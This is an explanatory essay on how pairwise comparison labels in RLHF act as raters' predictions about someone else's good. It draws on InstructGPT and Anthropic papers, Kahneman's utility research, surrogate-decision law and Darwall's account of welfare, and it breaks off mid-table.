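# Pairwise comparison labels as judgments about someone else's good

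## Who labels, who asked and who uses the answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which learn to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train them further to answer requests in ways people find useful. In part of this further training, a rater (a person or an AI system) reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a comparison label. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. They then adjust the assistant until its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

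The rater usually will not use either response, so the label is a forecast of which one would be worth more to the person who asked, even though it looks like a statement of preference.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether she may leave her flat early. In response A, the assistant answers yes and drafts a notice to her landlord. In response B, it answers that this depends on whether her lease has a break clause (a term that lets the tenant end the lease early) and asks her to check. If the lease has such a clause and she meets its conditions, A saves her an evening's work and B only delays her. If it has none, A may lead her to move out while she still owes rent. A rater choosing between them sees her question and both responses, but not her lease.

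### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Paid contractors first wrote example answers to a set of requests, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The resulting model then produced several responses to each of a larger set of requests. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one because a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. The reward model learned from one comparison label for each pair.

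In the last stage, the assistant responded to requests, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for diverging from the starting model, to limit how far the assistant could exploit the reward model's mistakes. The 31,144 customer requests used in this stage had no human labels. The reward model's score stood in for a contractor's choice, which had itself stood in for the customer's.

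What links choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take a score of 2 for A and 1 for B. The difference is 1, and the formula puts the chance that a rater picks A at 73 per cent. With equal scores the chance is 50 per cent, and with a difference of 2 it is 88. Scores of 102 and 101 give 73 per cent again, because only the difference enters. The zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own model answers averaged 0.

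Fitting the reward model reverses this process, inferring scores from choices. For each label, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to reduce it. In the case above, the negative logarithm is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B, and the less likely label changes the scores more. If 73 of 100 raters pick A for the same pair, the best-fitting difference in scores is almost exactly 1.

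So a difference in scores measures how often similar raters, shown the same information, pick one response over the other. The formula has no term for the person who will use the response or for how much she stands to lose. A high score also doesn't mean that a response is correct. As Lambert's chapter on preference data points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and every answer shown can be wrong.

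### Three roles and four ways to fill them

One person writes the request, someone compares the responses, and someone uses an answer. The tenant writes the request and uses the answer, so she is the end user. If she also chose between A and B, her choice would be a first-party label, while a choice by anyone else is a third-party label. Developers have filled these roles in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who writes the request | Who gives the label | Whom the response is for |
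|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors label customers' requests | A customer | A contractor | The customer, or the customer's own users |
| Crowdworkers write requests in order to rate the answers | A crowdworker | The same crowdworker | Usually nobody |
| Users vote on their own requests | A user | The same user | The same user, if the need is real |
| AI judges | A person, or another language model | A language model | The person who asked, if there is one |

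InstructGPT belongs in the first row. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and selected them with a screening test. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which developers build on its models, submitted four-fifths of the requests used to train the reward model (26,584 of 33,207), and contractors wrote the rest. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment on most comparisons, although contractors disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time.

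The contractors knew the customers only through the text of the request. One sample request in the paper, which the researchers modeled on real ones, asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Which ideas would help depends on the career and on what has gone wrong with it, and a contractor could not find out either. Ouyang and colleagues note that labelers could misunderstand what a user meant, and in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" they write that labelers "don't have visibility into the contexts" in which a request or a response will appear. Early in the project, contractors had to mark whether a response was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response.

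OpenAI's annotations mark 7.9 per cent of the reward model's training requests as ambiguous. The tenant's question would probably not be marked ambiguous, because its wording is clear. A rater could answer it confidently without noticing that the answer depends on a document nobody has attached.

"Who are we aligning to?" also identifies people other than the contractors who influenced the labels. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room, so their views shaped the choices. Customers supplied most of the requests, and for most of the project OpenAI picked its customers from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's own networks. A customer may also be a business with users of its own. Another sample request is the script of a chat in which somebody wants to cancel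 a subscription. The developer who typed it and the subscriber who would read the reply are different people, quite possibly with opposed interests. Ouyang and colleagues describe a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. They do not claim that labelers, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences.

Paid labelling continued after InstructGPT. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, under contracts where about $500,000 is considered small. He also calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

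Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put the request and the label in the same hands. Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited crowdworkers, people who take on small paid jobs online, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A worker asked the assistant for help with any task that text could convey, read two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then went on from that response, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. (For a separate set of labels, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse one.)

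A crowdworker who writes her own question knows what she meant by it, an advantage the InstructGPT contractors lacked. But she asked it because her job was to ask questions. If she typed in the tenant's question, she might have no lease or landlord, and her label would be third-party in an odd sense, because there would be no end user. This may affect her judgment. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts much, and they found that workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which someone who needed the linked page would presumably have noticed by clicking.

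Anthropic's interface also let workers record how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic left out the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a choice about tone would count as much as one that might affect whether someone could pay their rent.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, may actually want answers to the requests they type. Each visitor types a request, reads answers from two models whose names stay hidden until after the vote, and picks one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site does not set requests in advance, and that they chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used a public log of 1,799,991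 such votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

Arena uses its votes to rank models. Companies collect similar choices inside their own products. Lambert, for example, reproduces a ChatGPT screen that showed him two answers side by side. Whether such choices are used to train later models or only to evaluate them varies by application.

A tenant who voted on her own question could check her lease before voting. It is unknown how many visitors do anything like this, because the public log contains neither requests nor answers. Some visitors probably come to test the models and have no use for the answers. Even a visitor with a real need votes before acting on the answer. The tenant clicks on A or B before she has sent the notice or heard from the landlord.

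Lambert also lists as an open question whether the person who asks should be the rater at all, and credits the thought to John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's authors. The worry is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. The tenant hopes to leave, so she might prefer response A because it is what she hoped to read, while a stranger has no such stake in the answer. But a long conversation is hard to label if the person writing the requests isn't allowed to choose between the responses, because the next request has to follow from the response chosen.

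*Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper drafted by Yuntao Bai and Jared Kaplan, used a language model instead of human raters to compare responses for harmlessness. The model received a conversation, a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and two responses marked (A) and (B). The researchers used the probability that the model gave to each letter as the label, so a label could be 0.8 for A where a human rater would have picked A. The rest of the process was the same as with human labels. Anthropic made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. A language model had also written some of the requests, and in those cases no person asked the question, labeled the responses or used the answer.

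Some developers now use no human labels. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on language models for Cantonese, gives lack of resources as the reason. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the candidate responses, and the team used the scores to build pairs, including 12,204 for the smaller of its two models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, includes instructions for a judge model to rate a response from 1 to 10 for usefulness, accuracy and several other qualities. Both teams then used direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

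A judge of this kind works from the same text as a contractor, which doesn't include the tenant's lease. There is no public information on how often such judges now choose between answers for the largest assistants. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Someone who asks one of these assistants the tenant's question today therefore cannot tell who or what supplied the labels behind the answer.

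## Kahneman's kinds of utility and where a rater's label falls

A rater who picks one of two responses is forecasting which will be worth more to the person who asked, but "worth more" can mean several things. The tenant might choose one response if she saw both, have an easier few months because of the other, and look back a year later with no strong feelings about either. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, studied how people's choices, experiences and memories can differ in this way. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) defines the corresponding kinds of utility and sets out the mathematics. The paper deals with patients, consumers and students holding a hand in cold water. It doesn't discuss AI, but its definitions are exact enough to test a comparison label against.

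### Choosing, living through and remembering

Economists usually use "utility" to mean the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices. They infer this weight from her choices and then use it to explain them. Kahneman and colleagues call this decision utility. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who introduced the concept in the eighteenth century, used it to mean pleasure and pain. Kahneman and colleagues call this older sense experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome is to the person who lives through it. Economists dropped the older sense because they thought nobody could measure it and nobody needed to, since a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose them.

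The paper's first example is a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him a painful electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. Someone who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good, though anyone with him in the kitchen could tell that the left one hurts him.

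The theory's basic unit of experience is instant utility, how good or bad a single moment feels. Researchers measure it by asking people to report their feelings as they have them, for example by giving a number every minute or moving a sliding knob. Kahneman and colleagues argue that this is no stranger than measuring how loud a noise seems. Loudness is private too, yet people's reports of it rise with the physical sound in much the same way across people. People also recognize a zero on the scale of pleasure, a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

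Remembered utility is a person's later overall evaluation of an episode they lived through. It can differ a good deal from the moments it summarizes, as Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) found in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two male students each went through two trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter let the water warm to about 15°C without telling him. The water still hurt, but for most students it hurt less. Each student then chose which trial to repeat.

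Of the 32 students, 22 picked the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus an extra half-minute. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt milder. Seventeen of the 21 students whose reported pain fell by at least two points at the end (on a scale from 0 to 14) chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 whose pain hardly fell.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last. For the 21 students, pain averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain at 60 seconds was the worst, the rule gives 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, so the longer trial leaves a milder memory. An episode's length has little or no separate effect, which they call duration neglect. Most of the students could say which trial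 had been longer but didn't use this when choosing.

The same pattern appeared in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and later rated the total pain. The average of peak and end discomfort correlated at .67 with the later rating (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Duration correlated at only .03, although the procedures lasted from four minutes to more than an hour. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a later trial with 682 patients, in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute at the end for a randomly chosen half. For many patients that minute was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before, and on average this half remembered the procedure as less bad.

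To call any of these evaluations mistaken, one needs a standard for how good or bad the whole episode really was. Kahneman and colleagues propose one, total utility. Draw a curve of how a person feels at each moment, above zero for pleasant and below zero for unpleasant. They then assume three things about the value of the whole curve:

- Adding a neutral stretch does not change it.
- Making a moment better never lowers it.
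- Replacing one part of the curve with a part that has higher total utility raises it, whatever comes before or after.

The last assumption makes the parts separable, and most of the later criticism concerns it. Given a technical condition about continuity, the paper proves that all three hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

$$U = \int_0^d v(u(t))\,dt$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, $d$ is the length of the episode, and $v$ rescales the reports so that they can be added up, keeping their order and leaving zero at zero. After rescaling, five minutes of pain at level 2 count the same as ten minutes at level 1. The order of the moments makes no difference, and extra pain can never raise the total, so the long cold-water trial cannot be the better one.

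The paper offers less on predicted utility, a belief about the experienced utility an outcome will have. These beliefs are often inaccurate. In two experiments, people failed to predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change as they had it repeatedly over a week. Most people are also surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not particularly happy. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) attributes such errors to people underestimating how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerating the importance of whatever they are attending to at the moment.

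### Testing the label against each kind

Suppose a contractor reads the tenant's question, picks response A, which drafts the notice to her landlord, and moves on to the next pair.

The contractor's label is not the tenant's decision utility, because he made the choice and she didn't. She might also have picked A, but his click is evidence of that only if contractors choose as tenants would. A reward model's scores are learned from choices like his and used to predict more of them, which is how economists use decision utility. If the scores are anyone's decision utility, they are the raters' as a group.

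Health economists have a similar problem. They count a year in poor health as some fraction of a healthy year, and in Britain they get the fraction by surveying the general public. They may ask a sighted person how many years of life he would give up to avoid being blind. Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs Versus Experience*, a lecture to health economists, asked whose decision utility such surveys measure. He thought the sighted respondent was in effect reporting how afraid he was of going blind. Patients tend to rate their own condition as less bad than the public does, so the fraction depends a good deal on who is surveyed. The contractor is one step further removed, because he isn't even choosing for an imagined version of himself.

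The label is not experienced utility either. If the lease has no break clause, the tenant may pay rent for months on a flat she has left. The contractor only read two short texts. A researcher could in principle ask the tenant at random moments during those months how she felt, but a comparison label contains no such record.

Her remembered utility would be her answer when a friend asks, a year later, how leaving the flat went. The contractor has no such episode to recall. He may once have moved out of a flat himself, but then what he remembers is his own lease and his own landlord. (Her memory could be a poor guide as well. If an ugly dispute ended with the landlord being unexpectedly kind, the peak-end rule would predict a milder memory than the months of rent warrant. But the experiments behind the rule used short episodes in which people were passive, so it may not carry over to a year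 of someone's life.)

That leaves predicted utility, which comes closest. The contractor believes that the tenant will be better off with A, and the label records this belief. Kahneman and colleagues define predicted utility as a belief about experienced utility, without specifying whose experience. In most of their examples, people forecast their own tastes. But they also discuss beliefs about paraplegics and lottery winners, which are mostly beliefs about other people, so their usage covers the contractor's case.

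The match is still imperfect, because a belief about how well things will go for the tenant has a size and the label gives only an order. Say the contractor thinks that four in five leases like hers have a break clause and that she would meet its conditions. Let the evening's work that A saves her count as a gain of 1, and the months of rent she may owe without such a clause count as a loss of 50. Relative to B, response A is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 50, or −9.2. A contractor who works this out picks B. One who only asks which response is more likely to be right picks A, and the label doesn't show which question he considered. A label for B would also be the same whether B was better by 9.2 or only slightly better.

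The label also lacks the neutral point of Kahneman's scale, so it doesn't show whether both responses would leave the tenant worse off than if she had never asked.

The contractor may be considering something other than her pleasure. The news that she has to check her lease is unwelcome, but he might still prefer B because it is accurate or because it leaves the decision with her. Many accounts of what is good for a person include more than how she feels, and a rater can apply one without having heard of it.

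Labelling is also his job, and if he suspects that whoever checks his work likes complete, confident answers, he has a reason to pick A whatever he believes about the tenant. His label is then a prediction of what a checker will accept. Most contractors are presumably trying both to choose what is good for the user and to satisfy the checker. These aims usually favour the same answer, so it is hard to tell from the labels how much weight each has.

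If the tenant labeled the two texts herself, her label would reflect her decision utility, at least for those texts. But it would also rest on a prediction, since she would not yet have acted on either.

### Observers track other people's memories and share their errors

If a third-party label is a prediction about someone else's experience, its value depends on how well people can judge such things. The colonoscopy study offers some evidence. For 53 patients, an observer in the room estimated discomfort every 60 seconds, replacing the patients' own minute-by-minute reports. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated .71 with the patients' later evaluations, about as well as the average of patients' own ratings did in the main study (.67). The physicians who performed the procedure also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and their ratings correlated .67 with the patients'.

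So an attentive observer can tell fairly well how bad someone will later say an experience was. But the physicians also neglected duration, as the patients did. When asked whether the patient should have had more anesthetic, they gave answers that were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken (.05). Their judgments matched the patient's remembered utility, including its main flaw. A physician who agreed perfectly with a patient would be exactly as wrong as the patient about the total pain. More physicians would not help, because the error is systematic and leans the same way across raters.

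Unlike the hospital observers, who could see the patient wince, participants in another experiment described in Kahneman and colleagues' 1993 paper judged a stranger's discomfort from written numbers alone. They read a series of ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes by someone enduring, say, loud drilling, and then judged the whole episode. Peak and end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their judgments, and duration for only 3 per cent more. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though they could see that it added five minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a lower peak-end average (6 against 8) but a higher total (19 against 15).

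The experiment closest to labelling used film clips. Participants watched 16 short, plotless clips, half of them pleasant (a coral reef) and half unpleasant (an amputation). Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. In one variant of the study, participants then ranked the clips to help the researchers compile videotapes for future viewers. For the unpleasant tape, they had to minimize the unpleasantness for most people. Like a comparison label, the ranking gives an order without amounts and is made for someone else's benefit. Clip length had no effect on the rankings. If anything, the rankers were better placed to judge than a contractor is, because they had watched the clips themselves, while the contractor has not lived through either of the tenant's possible futures.

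Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people judged written records of a short and a long trial. When people had to choose between the two records, they almost always picked the one with less pain. When they judged records one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule and rated the longer trial as milder. Seeing both options together apparently makes it obvious that one contains everything bad in the other, plus more. This is a reason to prefer comparison labels to separate scores, at least for differences that are visible on the screen. If two draft notices were identical except that one had the wrong date, a rater would probably catch it. But the difference between the tenant's two responses depends on a clause in a lease, which seeing them together does not reveal.

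Duration neglect also seems to be a matter of attention, since people agree that the length of a painful episode matters once somebody points it out. A rater who didn't consider how long the tenant might keep paying rent could perhaps do better if the instructions mentioned it, though none of these experiments tested this.

These results all come from short episodes of a single kind of feeling, and Kahneman and colleagues call them illustrative for that reason. The observers also had a live patient, a list of ratings or their own viewing to go by, while a contractor has only a line or two of text from somebody he will never meet. The correlation of .71 is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on his accuracy than to an estimate of it.

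### Objections, and the limits the paper sets

Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", which they say is certainly true of some human outcomes but not all. Despite the title, they do not claim, as Bentham did, that pleasure and pain are all that matters. A painful medical procedure is an easy case, but the tenant's is harder because part of what is at stake for her is whether she owes money, and she can owe money without feeling anything about it.

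Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, proposes two conditions under which someone could make this separate judgment. The measurement has to capture everything relevant in how a person feels at each moment, and the episode has to be independent, meaning that it could be added to a life without changing the rest of it. Read doubts that many episodes qualify. People look forward to a party and talk about it afterward, and these feelings are part of what they got from the party. He could not think of a single fully independent episode, and he specifically rules out painful colonoscopies. It is just as hard to say when the tenant's episode would end. It could be when she sends the notice, when she makes her last rent payment, or when a new landlord asks the old one for a reference.

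Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, examines each axiom of the theory and finds separability among the most doubtful. Say John plays football and then has a beer. His enjoyment is 6 during the match, while he looks forward to the beer, and 7 during the beer, for a total of 13. On another day he has the beer first, and his enjoyment is 5 during the beer and −3 while he runs around on a full stomach, for a total of 2. The order matters. Kahneman and colleagues anticipated this kind of case. They add up feelings, and John's feelings were different on the two days, so the totals should differ.

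I think that would settle the arithmetic if the feelings were all one needed to value.

But a developer needs a value for a response, which is an event in somebody's day, and the theory doesn't assign a fixed value to a single event. If two tenants type the same question, Response B is useful to the one who has never looked at her lease but not to the one who read it that morning. Mitrouchev suggests that separability is plausible only for episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other.

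He also discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give a person nothing but pleasure for as long as she stayed connected to it. Nozick thought there were good reasons to refuse, including that people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Anyone who agrees will not want raters to pick whichever response would feel best to the user, even if raters could predict this perfectly.

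In his lecture, Kahneman said that he had given up his 1997 position, which measured well-being by duration-weighted experience. He now held a hybrid view that counts both how people feel from moment to moment and how satisfied they are with their lives. The correlation between the two is only about 0.4, so neither can substitute for the other. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he went further and said that people want to be satisfied with their lives, looking back on the story they tell about them, rather than happy in the sense he had been measuring.

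If that is right, remembered utility is at least part of what one should aim for, and it is less clear that the 17 students made a mistake. The physicians also look better, because they tracked the patients' memory of the procedure.

Mitrouchev also doubts that decision utility and experienced utility differ as often as the theory suggests. He cites a 2017 study by Akay and colleagues, who compared the preferences of British households with their reported well-being and found the two strikingly similar on average. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to overrule people's choices about their own lives. But it gives little support to third-party labels, because if the tenant's choices are a good guide to her well-being, that is a reason to ask her.

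Consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should settle what counts as good for them, also cannot support a third-party label, because the person choosing is not the consumer. Kahneman and colleagues think their experiments weaken one argument for the principle, that people generally know what is good for them. They do not conclude that others should choose instead, since freedom is valuable and people with the power to coerce may abuse it. The 1993 paper adds a case where it is unclear which choice to respect. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, but patients who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally prefer to repeat the longer one.

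Kahneman ended his lecture by saying that no single number is the utility of a state of health. He wanted researchers to collect several measures and policymakers to decide how to trade them off "rather than pretend that survey respondents can solve it". A contractor comparing two responses has to combine the tenant's feelings, her money and her right to decide for herself into a single choice. The developer can tell him in the instructions how to weigh them, or leave it to him.

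## What raters are told to judge

The contractor who compares the two responses to the tenant could ask himself which one she would choose if she saw both (the choice question), which would satisfy her more (the satisfaction question), or which would do her more good (the benefit question). Often the same response wins on all three, and then it doesn't matter which question he asks.

It can matter a good deal for the tenant. Suppose her lease has no break clause and she is desperate to leave. She would probably choose response A, which tells her she may go and gives her a finished notice, and she would be satisfied with it that evening. But response B would do her more good, because it would lead her to check her lease before she moved out and still owed rent.

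A tenant who once regretted acting on a confident answer might choose B instead. She might then spend an hour looking for the lease and end up annoyed and less satisfied than she would have been with A.

Waiting to see what happens brings satisfaction closer to benefit, but the two can still differ. Suppose her lease requires only one month's notice, but the letter in A gives two. She pays a month's rent she didn't owe, never finds out, and stays satisfied with A.

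### The wording of the instructions

A labeler working on InstructGPT would have found more than one of these questions in the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for their final evaluations. Labelers had to judge whether an output would "help the user solve their task", which included answering the question the user had meant to ask. This is close to the benefit question, though limited to the task the user has set. If two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers faced the benefit question directly, because they had to judge which output was more likely to harm an end user.

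For borderline cases, OpenAI added a guiding principle: which output "would you rather receive" from an assistant trying to help you with the task? This has the labeler judge his own good instead of the user's. A labeler who likes short answers, or who has never signed a lease, can follow the principle faithfully and learn nothing about the tenant. In its defence, people usually work out what others need by imagining themselves in the same position, but a labeler who knows so little about the tenant fills the gaps from his own life, and he does so in borderline cases, where he has the least else to go on.

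The rest of the excerpt favours B. Labelers were supposed to mark down an output for assuming context that the user hadn't given, and A assumes a break clause. They could prefer a much more helpful output that was slightly less truthful, but not in high-stakes domains, which OpenAI said included legal advice. During training, however, OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, which gave them more reason to pick A. The same labeler could therefore have picked A when labeling data for the reward model and B when evaluating the finished assistant, even though the tenant's situation was the same.

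OpenAI also told evaluation labelers to mark two outputs as tied if they couldn't tell which was more likely to harm the end user. It dropped ties when training the reward model. If labelers used the same rule on the training data, the cases where they couldn't compare the likely harm had no effect on the reward model's scores.

Some recent studies ask raters only for their own preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how assistants should use what they remember about people, participants picked the answer "they would prefer to receive". For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared AI-written answers with real ones from an online discussion platform and said which they would "prefer to like or endorse". The study was about what readers engage with, and the students regularly used such platforms, so the researchers needed to know the students'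 own taste. But a reader can endorse an answer because it is witty, even if the person who posted the question needs something else. A developer who trained an assistant on such choices would be treating what the audience likes as what is good for the asker.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives raters less room to apply their own taste. Sixteen annotators read pairs of research reports and picked the one that better satisfied "the information need expressed in" the query. This is a narrow form of the benefit question because it covers only the need the user put into words. The tenant asked whether she may leave. She also needs to know that the answer depends on a break clause, but she can't express that need if she has never heard of one.

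*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) poses the choice question in its purest form. An AI judge predicts which of two websites a human user would prefer, and its prediction is checked against that user's vote. The released dataset contains 6,858 comparisons, limited to those where the user spent between one and ten minutes trying out the sites. Each prediction is either right or wrong, which is rare in this field. But a judge would be marked wrong if it rejected the user's preferred site because of a serious fault the user had missed.

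In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked AI judges which assistant a user would likely find more satisfying. The assistants helped simulated users book hotels and restaurants, and a language model played each user by acting out a personality trait. The researchers measured booking success separately and told the judges to ignore it. Because no real user with the trait rated anything, the researchers call the result "an observer judgment of presumed satisfaction". A rater who applied the same rule to the tenant would have to disregard whether she ended up owing rent.

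Their results suggest that the choice of question matters in practice. Assistants that knew the user's trait won 57 per cent of comparisons with assistants that didn't, and lost 39 per cent. But their average score for truthfulness was lower (4.54 against 4.71, on a scale from 1 to 5). Among users acting out openness to experience, the informed assistants won 82 per cent of comparisons but scored 3.95 for truthfulness, against 4.56 for the uninformed ones. Both kinds of assistant met these users' requirements about equally well. Still, a developer who trained only on presumed satisfaction would have rewarded the less truthful assistant.

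In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), six graduate students compared answers to coding problems and judged which better served a described user, either a novice who values detailed explanations or an advanced developer who wants brief, technical ones. The researchers told the students that correctness was not the criterion, so they were judging fit with the user's tastes, which is somewhere between choice and satisfaction. "Served" sounds like the benefit question, but a judgment of benefit would have to consider correctness, because an incorrect program rarely does anyone much good.

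Raters can use a description in place of their own taste, but the students said it was still hard to judge requests that involved technical preferences they didn't share or understand. Some skimmed long answers and fell back on heuristics.

The verdicts of the study's AI judges depended heavily on the user described to them. On one set of benchmark problems, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller OpenAI model in 3 per cent of comparisons when the user was described as a beginner and in 91 per cent when the user was described as an advanced developer, although the requests were identical. A rater who is given no description has to imagine a user, and will find it easiest to imagine himself.

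### Deciding for a patient who cannot decide

Courts and doctors have had to separate the choice question from the benefit question because some patients cannot make their own decisions. In a substituted judgment, the person deciding for the patient tries to make the decision the patient would have made. In a best-interests judgment, that person chooses what would be good for the patient. Neither judgment is based on what the person deciding would want for themselves.

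The highest court of Massachusetts used substituted judgment in a 1977 opinion about Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. Most people with his illness chose chemotherapy, but the court held that this did not settle what he would have chosen. He would have suffered the side effects without understanding why, and the court approved withholding the treatment. Four years later, New York's highest court refused to reason this way about John Storar, who had cancer and had never been able to make medical decisions. The court said that asking what he would want if he were competent was like asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. It ruled that doctors should have been allowed to continue the blood transfusions his mother wanted to stop.

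A contractor's position is closer to the New York court's. The tenant has wishes, but the contractor has only a line or two of text to infer them from. A patient's surrogate is usually a relative who has known the patient for years, though relatives often guess wrong too. When there is too little evidence of what the patient would have wanted, American practice generally turns to the patient's best interests. By the same reasoning, the contractor should usually answer the benefit question, which favours B because it at worst delays the tenant.

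Someone judging another person's best interests can also end up applying his own taste, if he assumes that what he values is good for everyone. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is meant to prevent this by requiring him to consider the person's past and present wishes, her feelings, and the beliefs and values that would influence her. By this standard, the tenant's evident wish to leave would count when judging what is good for her, but it wouldn't settle the matter.

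The comparison is limited because the tenant, unlike a patient who needs a surrogate, can decide for herself. The contractor decides for her because this is cheaper and quicker for the company than asking her.

### Wanting something for her sake

The philosopher Stephen Darwall offers a more exact version of the benefit question in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). On his account, something is good for a person if one should want it for her insofar as one cares about her.

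This explains why what a person chooses can differ from what benefits her, even when she makes no mistake. Suppose the tenant has read her lease, knows she will owe four months' rent, and wants to leave anyway to nurse her father. She may be right to go. A friend thinking only of her good might still wish she could stay, because she will lose money and sleep by going. People reasonably want many things besides their own good, so even a fully informed choice doesn't show what is good for the chooser.

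The account also gives a rater a definite question to ask, namely what someone who cared about the tenant should want for her. He can answer it without feeling anything for her himself, and his liking for short answers and the standards of whoever checks his work are irrelevant to it.

One objection is that the account is circular. Caring about someone seems to consist largely of wanting things to go well for her, and if so, Darwall has explained her good in terms of itself. He replies that care is a distinct psychological state directed at the person, not at her welfare. We can recognize it in a parent comforting a hurt child without a theory of what is good for the child, so we can use it to explain what welfare is.

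If care is recognizable in this way, the reply removes the circularity but doesn't give the rater a test. Two contractors could both imagine caring about the tenant, yet one might want to keep her out of debt and the other to get her out of a flat that makes her miserable. Darwall's account identifies what they disagree about, but they would still have to argue about which of these one should want for her.

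Darwall also distinguishes care from respect. Someone who respects the tenant may give her the help she asked for even if they think it is bad for her. A rater who takes this distinction seriously might sometimes prefer the response that does her less good.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Even when a rater knows which question he is answering, his answer can play different roles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. The rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide. He should then answer as they would, and they can overrule him freely. He may instead supply independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or he may have authority, so that who he is gives the designers a reason to act on his decision even if they think he is mistaken.

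Coyne works out in general terms what each model implies for choosing raters and handling disagreement. The models give quite different results when applied to a label about what is good for the tenant.

| The label is | Who should rate | What makes a label wrong | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | The designers would have picked the other response | Noise |
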